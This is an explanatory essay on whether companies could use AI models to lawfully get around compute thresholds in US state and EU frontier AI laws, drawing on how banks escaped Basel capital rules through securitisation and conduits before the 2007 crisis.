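# Will AI-assisted regulatory arbitrage hollow out compute thresholds and frontier AI rules?

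## What do frontier AI rules cover, and what is regulatory arbitrage?

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these duties concern disclosure. A developer must publish its method for assessing severe risks, describe each new model it releases, and notify the authorities of certain incidents. The European Union has such a law, as do the US states of California, New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state statutes.

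Lawmakers can't directly measure how dangerous an AI model is, so they use proxies, namely how much computing went into training the model, how much money the company earns, and what kind of event has occurred. Any proxy can fail to track the danger it stands for, which makes regulatory arbitrage possible. In regulatory arbitrage, a company lawfully rearranges an activity so that a rule no longer applies, while the risk behind the rule remains. The term comes from finance, where banks have long done this with the rules on their capital. AI developers may be able to do the same, and unlike earlier generations of banks, they can use AI models that read statutes and do engineering work.

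### Measuring training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

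An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the American laws, would take about ten thousand of these chips running for a year. Real training runs fall well short of a chip's top speed, so they need more chips or more time.

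Outsiders seldom see a developer's chip logs, but they can estimate training compute from two other numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model first processes the token, using roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. The formula counts active parameters because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and the rest require almost no computation.

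At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is four percent below the American threshold of 10^26 and almost ten times the European threshold of 10^25.

The formula covers only pre-training, the long first run on a very large body of text. Developers then refine the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count this later training. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent of the pre-training compute, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure a model again each time someone fine-tuned it. American and European lawmakers chose to count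 later training anyway, which can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. If the developer in the example uses another 5 percent on reinforcement learning, the total rises to just over 10^26 and the model comes under California law.

### What the laws say

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It contains all three kinds of trigger.

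The first is a compute threshold. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, such a model is a "frontier developer".

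A revenue threshold then divides these developers into two tiers. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid the label merely by booking its revenue in a sister company.

SB 53's duties depend on the developer's tier. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, with facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single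 incident. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any risk assessments that concern their internal use of frontier models. The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company with a model above 10^26 operations has duties under the act but doesn't face that penalty.

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page explains that the office takes these reports and the internal-use summaries through one confidential portal. The act lists four categories of incident,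 and how well they fit the serious incidents of the past year is a separate question.

The threshold affects the other two triggers. Developers must report an incident only if it involves a frontier model, so a company with a frontier model can still choose whether to report incidents involving its models that use less compute. Whistleblower protection is wider, since it covers dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes.

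New York and Illinois borrowed most of this language. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in the version the state Senate engrossed.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | above 10^26 | above 10^26 | above 10^26 |
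| Revenue test for "large" developers | above $500 million | above $500 million | above $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes, from 2028 |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, main duties from 2028 |

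New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois requirements for whistleblower protection and registration with the state take effect in 2027, and those for the safety framework and audit take effect a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. Because the statutes share wording, a lawful way around the 10^26 definition in one state would very probably work in the other two.

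Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's guidelines let a developer contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk, according to the summary in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

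The European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and the criteria include benchmark results and the number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation. The text of Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons to do so.

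California's officials have no such powers. The Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, and the Legislature then decides. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis, legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns and, in the same round of changes, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is therefore not a frontier model in California, however capable it is. The same model would already exceed the EU's threshold, and EU officials could apply the rules to it even if it didn't.

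The two counts also differ in what they include. The AI Act's count includes the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, according to a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so it's arguable whether generating it is part of the "original training run".

As far as outsiders can tell, few models exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and European rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above that threshold (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Developers often publish too little for anyone to estimate a model's compute, so a model's absence from the upper group is weak evidence that it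 belongs in the lower one.

### Where the number came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations is older than any of the state laws. It appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the first measure in force anywhere to use a compute threshold. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models above the threshold, report how they protected the models' weights (the trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in 2025, but CSIS finds that 10^26 remains the reference point for most state bills.

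California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might "emerge as equally or even more dangerous". SB 53, which came out of the working group he convened afterwards, still uses a compute threshold. But the Legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

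### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for compute thresholds starts with scaling laws, the patterns that link training compute to a model's error rate. More compute, divided sensibly between parameters and data, leads to fewer errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to have wider abilities. Error rate is less closely tied to any particular ability, because some abilities appear rather suddenly as models grow.

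A developer also knows a model's training compute in advance, because it has to plan and pay for the chips. A regulator can test the model's capabilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release. Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the AI Act's recitals, training takes so much planning that a developer should know beforehand whether it will cross the threshold. In principle, outsiders can check the figure too, because the companies that rent out chips know how much a customer has used.

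Only a well-funded company can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so a high threshold also leaves universities and start-ups alone without a written exemption. One aim the California Legislature gave in its findings was to track "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

Compute is not a measure of danger, and advocates of compute thresholds don't claim it is. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They think evaluations of each model should then determine what precautions it needs, and they accept that some models above the threshold will be harmless and some below it risky. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes a similar position and adds that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique Heim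 and Koessler set out to answer, thought compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer that trains with less compute will generally get a less capable and less risky model. If this were always true, arbitrage against a compute threshold would be impossible by definition, since using less compute to avoid the rule would also reduce the risk the rule addresses.

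The argument is sound for a given architecture and training method, a condition Heim and Koessler state. It weakens once developers can make a model more capable while adding little to the compute count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. SB 53's count also excludes inference compute, the computing a finished model uses to answer a query, although a model that works longer on a problem can often solve harder ones. How robust compute thresholds are depends largely on how far developers can push such methods, which is an empirical question.

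### Arbitrage, evasion and drift

A powerful model can fall outside a rule in several ways, and these need different responses. The model from the earlier example can illustrate the differences.

Suppose its developer had planned to train on 42 trillion tokens, which would have taken 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP. After its lawyers point out that this exceeds the threshold, the company cuts the data to 40 trillion tokens, keeps later fine-tuning within the remaining 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and releases a model that is for practical purposes as capable as the one it planned. This is regulatory arbitrage. The company has broken no law, but the smaller model still poses any danger the larger one would have posed.

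Suppose instead that the company trains on all 42 trillion tokens, records only 40 trillion and publishes no transparency report. This is evasion, because the company has broken the rule and hidden it. Investigators, audits and whistleblowers are the usual remedies for evasion, but they are of little use against arbitrage, which involves no violation.

Threshold drift can happen without anyone planning it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that pace held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold. A company that then trained at that level would fall below the threshold by using only the compute it needed, perhaps without knowing the rules.

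A rule can also be too narrow from the start. An early version of New York's RAISE Act set a separate, lower threshold for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS points out that an equally powerful small model made with another technique might have fallen outside that clause even if its developer had done nothing to avoid it. Legislators later dropped the clause.

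Staying under a threshold is not always arbitrage. If a company does so by building a model that is actually weaker, the risk has gone down and regulators have no reason to object.

Arbitrage is hard to tell from drift because the two can look identical from outside. A developer may train a model with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP because its lawyers advised staying under 10^26, or because its data centre was too small for a larger run. An internal document that gives the threshold as the reason would settle the question. Without one, observers could look for models bunched just under 10^26, or for engineering choices that raise costs or reduce performance and make sense only as a way to stay below the threshold. If there is no such evidence, drift is the safer explanation, since developers have always had good commercial reasons to train with less compute.

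### Two ways AI could help

AI-assisted arbitrage takes two forms. In the first, a company gives a model the text of the law, its corporate structure and its training plans, and asks for lawful arrangements under which fewer duties apply. The model does the work of a tax adviser or regulatory lawyer, but faster and across many more possible arrangements. In the second, models do engineering that reduces the compute needed for a given ability. They might design better training methods, write and filter synthetic data, or run experiments to find where a training run wastes compute.

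Lawmakers can respond to the search for gaps by running the same search on a bill before they pass it and amending the wording to close any gaps they find. The engineering is harder to deal with, because a developer would want nearly all of it even if no threshold existed. An efficiency gain found by an AI model is part of arbitrage only when the company uses it to stay under a threshold it would otherwise have crossed. In all other cases, AI has only made the threshold drift faster. A company may not always know which of the two it is doing.

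### When a rule is hollow

A rule is hollowed out if it stays in force but the systems and events it was written for fall outside it. This differs from repeal, which is easy to see, as when a president revoked Executive Order 14110. A hollowed-out rule is harder to notice because companies keep filing reports under it and officials keep reading them.

Applying the test requires knowing what a rule was written for, and lawmakers have been fairly explicit about the purposes of these rules. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier of AI development, and whether "large frontier developer" still describes well-resourced companies at that frontier. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the 10^25 figure is meant to capture the most advanced models. For incident reporting,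 SB 53's findings refer to promptly informing the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

The test can be applied to each trigger separately by asking whether the most capable models exceed the compute threshold, whether the companies that build them meet the entity definition, and whether the most serious incidents require a report. A threshold is hollow if most of the leading models fall below it. One exception isn't enough, since any filter misses some cases. Drift can hollow out a rule as completely as arbitrage can, so motive doesn't affect the test, but it does affect the fix. Lowering the threshold may deal with drift for a few years, but a company that deliberately keeps its models below the current threshold will do the same with the new one.

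## How did banks move assets beyond the reach of capital rules?

Bank regulators have relied on proxies for much longer than AI regulators have. A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its owners' money, called capital. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive more defaults. Owners tend to want less capital, because the same profit on less capital is a higher return, so capital rules set a minimum. Regulators can't judge the risk of every loan, so they sort loans into categories and set the minimum by category.

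The first international agreement on bank capital was the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now usually called Basel I. The committee, made up of central banks and supervisors from twelve countries, gave internationally active banks until the end of 1992 to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. At least half of it had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves.

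To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage called a risk weight. For a single asset, the rule works out as:

required capital = amount of the asset × risk weight × 8%

Basel I had only five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent. A $100 loan to the government of a country in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had a weight of zero and required no capital. The same loan to a bank in one of those countries had a weight of 20 percent and required $1.60 of capital. A home mortgage required $4, and a loan to a private company required $8, whether the company was financially strong or close to bankruptcy.

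The committee also wanted to cover promises, such as a guarantee of someone else's debt, which don't appear among a bank's assets until the bank has to pay. It assigned each type of promise a "credit conversion factor", the percentage of its value that counted as a loan. An outright guarantee of a debt counted at 100 percent. A commitment to lend counted at 50 percent if it ran for more than a year and at zero otherwise. The committee described length as "a proxy for higher risk facilities" and considered the risk in short commitments too small to count. Banks later built a market of more than a trillion dollars, largely by using short commitments that counted at zero.

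The committee admitted that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements". It kept them simple partly so that supervisors could compare banks across countries, since one of its two aims was to stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting the rest.

### Selling safe loans and keeping risky ones

Suppose a bank has made two corporate loans of $100 each, one to a very safe company and one to a shaky company. The bank's own analysts think the first loan needs $1 of capital and the second needs $12, or $13 in total. Basel I requires $8 for each loan, or $16 in total, so at this point the bank must hold $3 more than its analysts think it needs.

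The safe loan is now a poor use of capital. It pays a low interest rate, and the bank must hold eight times as much capital against it as the analysts think it needs. If the bank sells it and lends the $100 to a second shaky company, it earns more interest and must still hold only $16. But its own analysts estimate that it now needs $24. Its reported capital ratio hasn't changed, but the bank is much more likely to fail.

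A review for the Basel Committee by Jackson, Furfine and colleagues examined whether banks had weakened the 1988 rule by moving to riskier assets with the same risk weight or by capital arbitrage. David Jones, a US Federal Reserve economist who took part in the review, described the arbitrage techniques in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000).

Most banks that did this used securitisation, in which a bank sells a pool of loans to a separate company, which pays for them by issuing securities to investors. If the investors take on the risk of default, the bank has less risk and should need less capital. But investors pay more for the securities if the bank promises to cover the first losses, a promise known as recourse. Suppose a pool of $100 will probably lose about $1. A bank that promises to cover the first $3 keeps nearly all the likely losses. US rules eventually capped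 the capital required for such a deal at the most the bank could lose under the contract, so the bank needed $3 of capital instead of $8.

In another technique, which Jones called remote origination, the bank arranged everything but the separate company made the loans. Because the bank had never owned the loans, US rules treated its promise to cover losses as a guarantee of another company's assets, and the bank needed capital only against the guaranteed amount. A bank that promised to cover the first $10 of losses on $100 of loans needed $8 of capital if it had sold the loans to the separate company, but only 80 cents if that company had made them.

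Jones estimated that by March 1998 the ten largest US banking groups had more than $200 billion of securitised assets outstanding, not counting mortgages, equal to about a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. This total overstates the arbitrage, because banks also securitise loans to raise money cheaply or to pass on risk. Jones didn't consider all of the arbitrage harmful. Where the rule required far more capital than a safe loan warranted, avoiding it let banks keep making such loans, which he compared to a safety valve. But supervisors could no longer use reported capital ratios to tell which banks were safe.

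### How a conduit worked

The technique that mattered most in the financial crisis used a company called a conduit. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) gives the most detailed account of how conduits worked.

A bank, known as the sponsor, set up the conduit as a legally separate company that only owned financial assets. The conduit bought loans or securities from the bank, its customers or the market, and typically held them for three to five years, until they were repaid. It raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt backed by the assets and usually due within 30 days. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which invest savers' cash and are allowed to hold only very safe debt. For as long as it held the assets, the conduit sold new paper every few weeks to pay off the old.

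This arrangement fails if investors stop buying new paper, since the conduit can't call in a four-year loan to repay a debt due tomorrow. The sponsoring bank therefore guaranteed to provide the money if that happened. The guarantee made the paper safe enough for money market funds, but it left the bank with the risk of the assets it had moved off its books.

The amount of capital a bank had to hold depended on the wording of the guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay off the paper whatever happened to the assets. Regulators treated this like owning the assets and required full capital. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. In theory, this covered a temporary shortage of cash and left investors with the risk of bad loans, so regulators accepted the zero factor for commitments of up to a year.

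Banks then defined default in a way that made the two guarantees almost the same. For rated assets, default usually meant a downgrade below investment grade, the line between safer and more speculative debt. For unrated assets, it meant that late payments had passed a set level. Rating agencies usually gave warning before a downgrade, and late payments built up slowly, while half of the outstanding paper fell due within 28 days. At the first bad news, investors could decline to buy new paper and collect their money from the bank before the assets were officially in default.

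The table shows how much capital a US bank had to hold against $100 of corporate loans with a risk weight of 100 percent. The 2004 figures come from *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), the Federal Register notice in which the four US banking agencies published their new rule on conduits.

| Where the $100 of loans is held | Conversion factor | Capital required |
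|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | none needed | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than one year | 50% | $4.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee of up to one year, before the 2004 rule | 0% | $0.00 |
| The same, as the agencies proposed in 2003 | 20% | $1.60 |
| The same, under the final 2004 rule | 10% | $0.80 |

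Banks usually needed a little more capital for actual conduits, because most sponsors added a credit guarantee covering 5 to 10 percent of the assets. For a conduit with $100 of assets and a 10 percent credit guarantee, the bank needed 80 cents of capital before 2004. Afterwards it needed $1.52, which was 80 cents for the credit guarantee and 72 cents for the liquidity guarantee on the other $90.

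Banks and rating agencies discussed the advantage openly. In a 2003 guide that Acharya and colleagues quote, the rating agency Moody's explained that a bank would need regulatory capital to lend to a customer directly, but could finance the same customer through a conduit without holding additional capital. The practice was lawful, and regulators could read about it in trade publications.

### Evidence that capital rules were the motive

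Banks had ordinary business reasons to sponsor conduits, such as earning fees and providing customers with cheap funding, so their existence doesn't prove arbitrage. Acharya and colleagues tested whether arbitrage was a motive, using Moody's records on all 938 conduits it rated between 2001 and 2009.

At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks, which face the strictest capital rules in finance, sponsored 74 percent of it. Liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent of the total and credit guarantees covered 13 percent. Financial companies outside the bank capital rules used liquidity guarantees far less than commercial banks did.

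Next they asked whether banks that were short of capital used conduits more. A bank that has successfully avoided the capital rule will report a healthy official capital ratio, so they used equity divided by total assets instead, for 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with lower equity ratios sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. An equity ratio one standard deviation lower (a typical difference between banks) was associated with additional conduit paper equal to about 10 percent of a bank's equity. The average bank had conduit paper equal to about 25 percent of its equity. The official ratio was only weakly related to conduit use, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

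Most persuasively, Acharya and colleagues found no sign that thinly capitalised banks sponsored more conduits with credit guarantees, which were nearly identical to the others but saved no capital. If these banks had simply liked the conduit business, they should have sponsored more of both kinds. The difference is hard to explain without the capital rule.

They also roughly estimated the profits. If shareholders expect a return 5 percentage points above the safe interest rate, avoiding $8 of capital on $100 of assets saves the bank 40 cents a year. Figures from two banks suggest that conduits earned about 10 cents a year on $100 of assets. If the sponsor had been required to hold full capital, it would have lost 30 cents a year instead.

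This calculation assumes that the assets had a risk weight of 100 percent, but many large conduits held top-rated (AAA) securities. By 2004, US rules gave such securities a weight of 20 percent. A US bank would therefore have saved only 8 cents by keeping them in a conduit, and could have made a small profit without the loophole. The argument is stronger for unrated loans and for European banks that still applied the original Basel weights.

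### The run of August 2007

Asset-backed commercial paper outstanding in the US market doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. By then it had become the country's largest money market instrument, ahead of Treasury bills. Most of the growth was in paper covered by commercial banks' liquidity guarantees, which rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

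On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities, because it could no longer value them. Investors in commercial paper began to worry about what conduits owned. The interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose in a day from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target rate. Many investors refused to buy new paper, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion.

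The conduits passed little of their risk to investors. Acharya and colleagues followed every conduit to the end of 2008 and found that investors holding 97.5 percent of the paper got all their money back. No paper with a liquidity guarantee defaulted. All the defaults were in conduits with weaker guarantees, such as those that let the conduit postpone repayment.

The banks took most of the losses. Nobody has published the actual losses on conduit assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. They estimated that sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors between about $2 billion and $5 billion. The totals depend on the assumed loss rates, but the split between banks and investors depends mainly on who was repaid, which is well documented.

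Investors seem to have understood that banks bore the risk of their conduits. In the three days around August 9, the shares of a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than those of a similar bank with no conduits. In the seven months before, exposure to conduits made no significant difference to bank shares.

Conduits let the 30 largest sponsors together avoid holding about $69 billion of capital, or 6 percent of what they had, again assuming a full 8 percent charge. Some banks were far more exposed than this average. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had guaranteed $12.5 billion of paper with $1.3 billion of capital, and it needed a rescue eight days after the run began. Citigroup's conduits, at $93 billion, were slightly larger than its entire core capital. An 8 percent charge wouldn't have covered all the losses at the worst-hit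 banks. Acharya and colleagues think it would mainly have discouraged banks from setting up conduits.

### The 2001 rule on recourse

US regulators had noticed the problems with securitisation long before 2007. In May 1994 the banking agencies proposed changing the capital rules for recourse and similar guarantees, according to a later proposal by the Federal Reserve (2000) and its fellow agencies. They proposed lowering the capital required for deals in which the bank kept only a small part of the risk, and raised the idea of using credit ratings to set capital for the risks that banks kept. Congress passed a law that year requiring the reduction, and the agencies carried it out. They didn't finish the rest, and published another proposal in November 1997 and two more in 2000.

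The agencies announced the final rule on November 29, 2001, seven and a half years after the 1994 notice, in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Adopt Recourse, Direct Credit Substitutes and Residual Interests Final Rule* (2001). The rule largely ended the advantage of remote origination by treating a bank's guarantee of another company's loans much like recourse on loans it had sold. For most "residual interests", the slices of a securitisation that take the first losses, banks now needed a dollar of capital for every dollar they kept. *Recourse and Residual Capital Rules*, a summary by the Washington consultancy FedFin, links that requirement to recent bank failures, which had made the rule more urgent.

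The 2001 rule left two gaps open. One was the zero factor for short liquidity guarantees, which is what conduits relied on.

The other concerned securitised credit card debt. These deals often had an "early amortisation" clause that repaid investors ahead of schedule if the loans began to go bad. This left the bank with more of the later losses, but it didn't have to hold capital against that risk. In 2000 the agencies proposed a capital charge, which FedFin notes could have been expensive for card issuers, but they left it out of the 2001 rule. They proposed a new version in 2003 and dropped it in 2004, on the grounds that Basel I's successor, Basel II, might soon deal with the matter.

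### Enron, the 2004 rule and the industry's letters

Accountants made the next attempt to close the loophole. The energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in off-balance-sheet companies built much like conduits, went bankrupt at the end of 2001. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, then began reviewing such companies. The conduit market had been growing quickly, but it stopped growing until late 2004, evidently because banks expected the loophole to close.

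FASB published its new rule, FIN 46, in January 2003 and a revised version that December. The rule required whoever bore most of a conduit's expected losses or gains to count the conduit's assets on their own balance sheet. For many conduits that was the sponsoring bank, which would ordinarily then have needed full capital for those assets.

The banking agencies prevented this by temporarily allowing banks, in October 2003, to leave the returning assets out of their risk-weighted total. They made the exemption permanent in July 2004. They explained in the Federal Register that sponsors "generally face limited risk exposure" to conduits. But they accepted that even short-term liquidity guarantees carried credit risk, and proposed raising the factor for these from zero to 20 percent.

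All 13 comment letters the agencies received supported the exemption. Seven commenters argued that 20 percent was too high because past losses had been low, and six suggested 5 to 10 percent instead. One warned that US banks would be at a disadvantage against foreign banks and other lenders. The agencies wrote that they "generally agree" and adopted 10 percent. They also relaxed a test of asset quality. Under the proposal, a guarantee would have lost its favourable treatment if the bank could use it to fund assets 60 days overdue. After five commenters objected, the final rule allowed up to 90 days.

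Besides citing the letters, the agencies justified choosing 10 percent by saying that bank examinations had shown the lower figure to be closer to the capital banks held internally for these guarantees. This is some evidence, but it reflected the banks' own view of a risk that had not yet been tested in a crisis. The agencies also turned down several requests. They refused to let each bank design its own asset quality test. They also blocked banks from moving the guarantees into their trading books, where different capital rules applied, because they foresaw arbitrage.

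Most importantly, the agencies refused one commenter's request to leave conduit assets out of the leverage ratio, a simpler US test that compares a bank's core capital with its total assets without risk weights. Any conduit that FIN 46 put back on a bank's balance sheet therefore still counted in that test.

Banks also found a way around FIN 46, which made a bank put a conduit on its balance sheet if the bank bore most of the conduit's expected losses. Expected loss is the chance of a default multiplied by the loss if one occurs. For highly rated assets this figure is tiny, even though the loss in a severe crisis could be huge. Banks therefore sold outside investors an "expected loss note", which absorbed most of the expected losses, and kept the risk of a large loss themselves. The conduit could then stay off the bank's balance sheet. According to an industry estimate cited by Acharya and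 colleagues, the notes equaled about 10 cents for every $100 of conduit assets. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper in this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books.

The market started growing again in late 2004, as the new rule took effect. Low interest rates and the housing boom also encouraged growth, so the timing alone doesn't show that the exemption caused it. But the increase was concentrated in commercial banks' liquidity guarantees, the product the exemption favoured, and Acharya and colleagues saw no similar change among sponsors that weren't banks.

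### Why Spanish banks had no conduits

Elsewhere in Europe, banks adopted international accounting standards that put conduits on their balance sheets, but most regulators still calculated capital as if the conduits were separate. Spain and Portugal instead required banks to hold as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on their own books. Acharya and colleagues found that Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if banks sponsored conduits only when doing so reduced the capital they needed.

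Spain probably differed partly because the Bank of Spain both supervised banks and wrote their accounting rules. It decided whether a bank had really got rid of a risk and how much capital the risk required. In the United States, FASB made the first decision and the banking agencies made the second, and in 2004 the agencies cancelled much of the effect of FASB's decision. Spain had also gone through a severe banking crisis in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which left its supervisors more cautious than most.

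Other countries could have copied the Spanish rule at little cost. If a conduit earned about 10 cents a year on $100, a bank giving up a $10 billion conduit would have lost roughly $10 million a year. These countries' reluctance fits a pattern that Cynthia Lichtenstein's *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals For International Convergence* pointed out when Basel I was still a proposal. All industrial countries benefit if international banks are sound, but each also wants its own banks to earn more than their foreign competitors. She quoted another writer, who called the result "an inbuilt tendency towards competitive deregulation". The commenter who warned in 2004 of a disadvantage for US banks was appealing to this interest, although Basel II was about to introduce the same 20 percent factor for many European banks.

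Blocking conduits protected Spanish banks only from conduits. Many of them later lost heavily on ordinary property loans at home.

### The repairs of 2009 and 2010

After the crisis, regulators closed the gaps. In June 2009 FASB replaced the expected-loss calculation for most such companies with a broader test. A bank now had to put a conduit on its balance sheet if it controlled the conduit's most important activities and could take significant losses or gains from it. Selling a small note to an outsider no longer kept the conduit off the balance sheet, because the bank still ran it and guaranteed its paper.

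In July 2009 the Basel Committee raised the Basel II conversion factor for short liquidity guarantees to securitisations from 20 to 50 percent, the same as for longer ones. Banks using the standard method would have to hold $4 of capital against a guarantee on $100 of corporate loans. In January 2010 the US agencies published a rule ending the exemption they had made permanent in 2004, though banks could phase in the change over the year. Conduit assets on a US bank's balance sheet now needed the same capital as the bank's other assets.

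FASB had begun its review after Enron collapsed in 2001, so this fix took about eight years, and the run on conduits came in the sixth year.

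## How did banks influence the measurements that set their capital?

A conduit cut a bank's required capital by holding the loans in another company. Banks also cut it while keeping the loans, by influencing the numbers that supervisors relied on. Some of those numbers came from the banks' own models. Others depended on the day they were measured, or on how large a bank chose to grow.

### Banks' own estimates of default

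The Basel Committee designed Basel II partly to remove banks' incentive to sell safe loans and keep risky ones. Under these rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could apply to use an "internal ratings-based" approach, in which the risk weight depends on the bank's own estimate of the risk.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, explained the approach in 2004. In the basic version, a bank estimates only the probability that a borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower will owe at default and what share of that the bank will lose. The committee's formula turns these estimates into a risk weight.

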